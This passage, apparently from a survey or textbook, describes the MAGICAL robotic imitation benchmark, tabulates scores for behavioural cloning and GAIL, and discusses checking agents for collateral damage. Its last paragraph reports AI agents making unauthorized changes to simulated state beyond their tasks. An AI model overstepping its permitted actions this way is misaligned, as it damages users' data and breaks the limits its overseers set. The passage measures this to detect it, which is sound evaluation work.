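*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of changing one aspect at a time to programs that imitate demonstrations. Its eight tasks take place in a flat simulated world, where a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. All the demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement. The tests then change one aspect, such as the blocks' colours, shapes or positions, and score each attempt from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for perfect performance.

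Several tasks include frame conditions. In one, the robot must push a block of the wrong colour out of its region without disturbing the other blocks. In another, it must find a duplicate of a block that is already in the target region, and it loses points if it knocks the original out of that region.

The researchers tested two standard methods. *Behavioural cloning* learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current image. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains the robot until a second program can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Average scores were:

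| Method | Original setting | Positions slightly changed | Positions randomized | Colours changed | Shapes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Behavioural cloning, no image variations | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no image variations | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Adding slightly rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of the training images helped behavioural cloning a good deal when objects moved slightly, but hardly at all when they moved to completely different places. Training on all the tasks together did not solve this problem either. Toyer and colleagues conclude that such techniques teach a program to ignore small differences in appearance, but not to behave differently when the demonstrator's intention requires it.

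Both methods copy behaviour without inferring an explicit goal, so the scores do not show how the goal-learning methods in earlier sections would perform. The problem persists in Zanchettin's 2025 assembly robot, which still needs a new demonstration for each new place.

A single score also doesn't show whether a robot lost points for not finishing or for disturbing something on the way. Tests of software agents can separate these failures more easily, since a program can save the complete state of a simulated office and compare every record afterwards. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, checks for success and also compares states to detect collateral damage.

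*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why the second check is necessary. It found that two models with nearly equal success rates differed threefold in unauthorized changes. The test started from a list of permitted changes. A tester who uses such a list can catch the broken vase without having thought of it in advance, which a list of forbidden changes would require. This approach also raises some false alarms, such as when the robot helpfully shuts a drawer.
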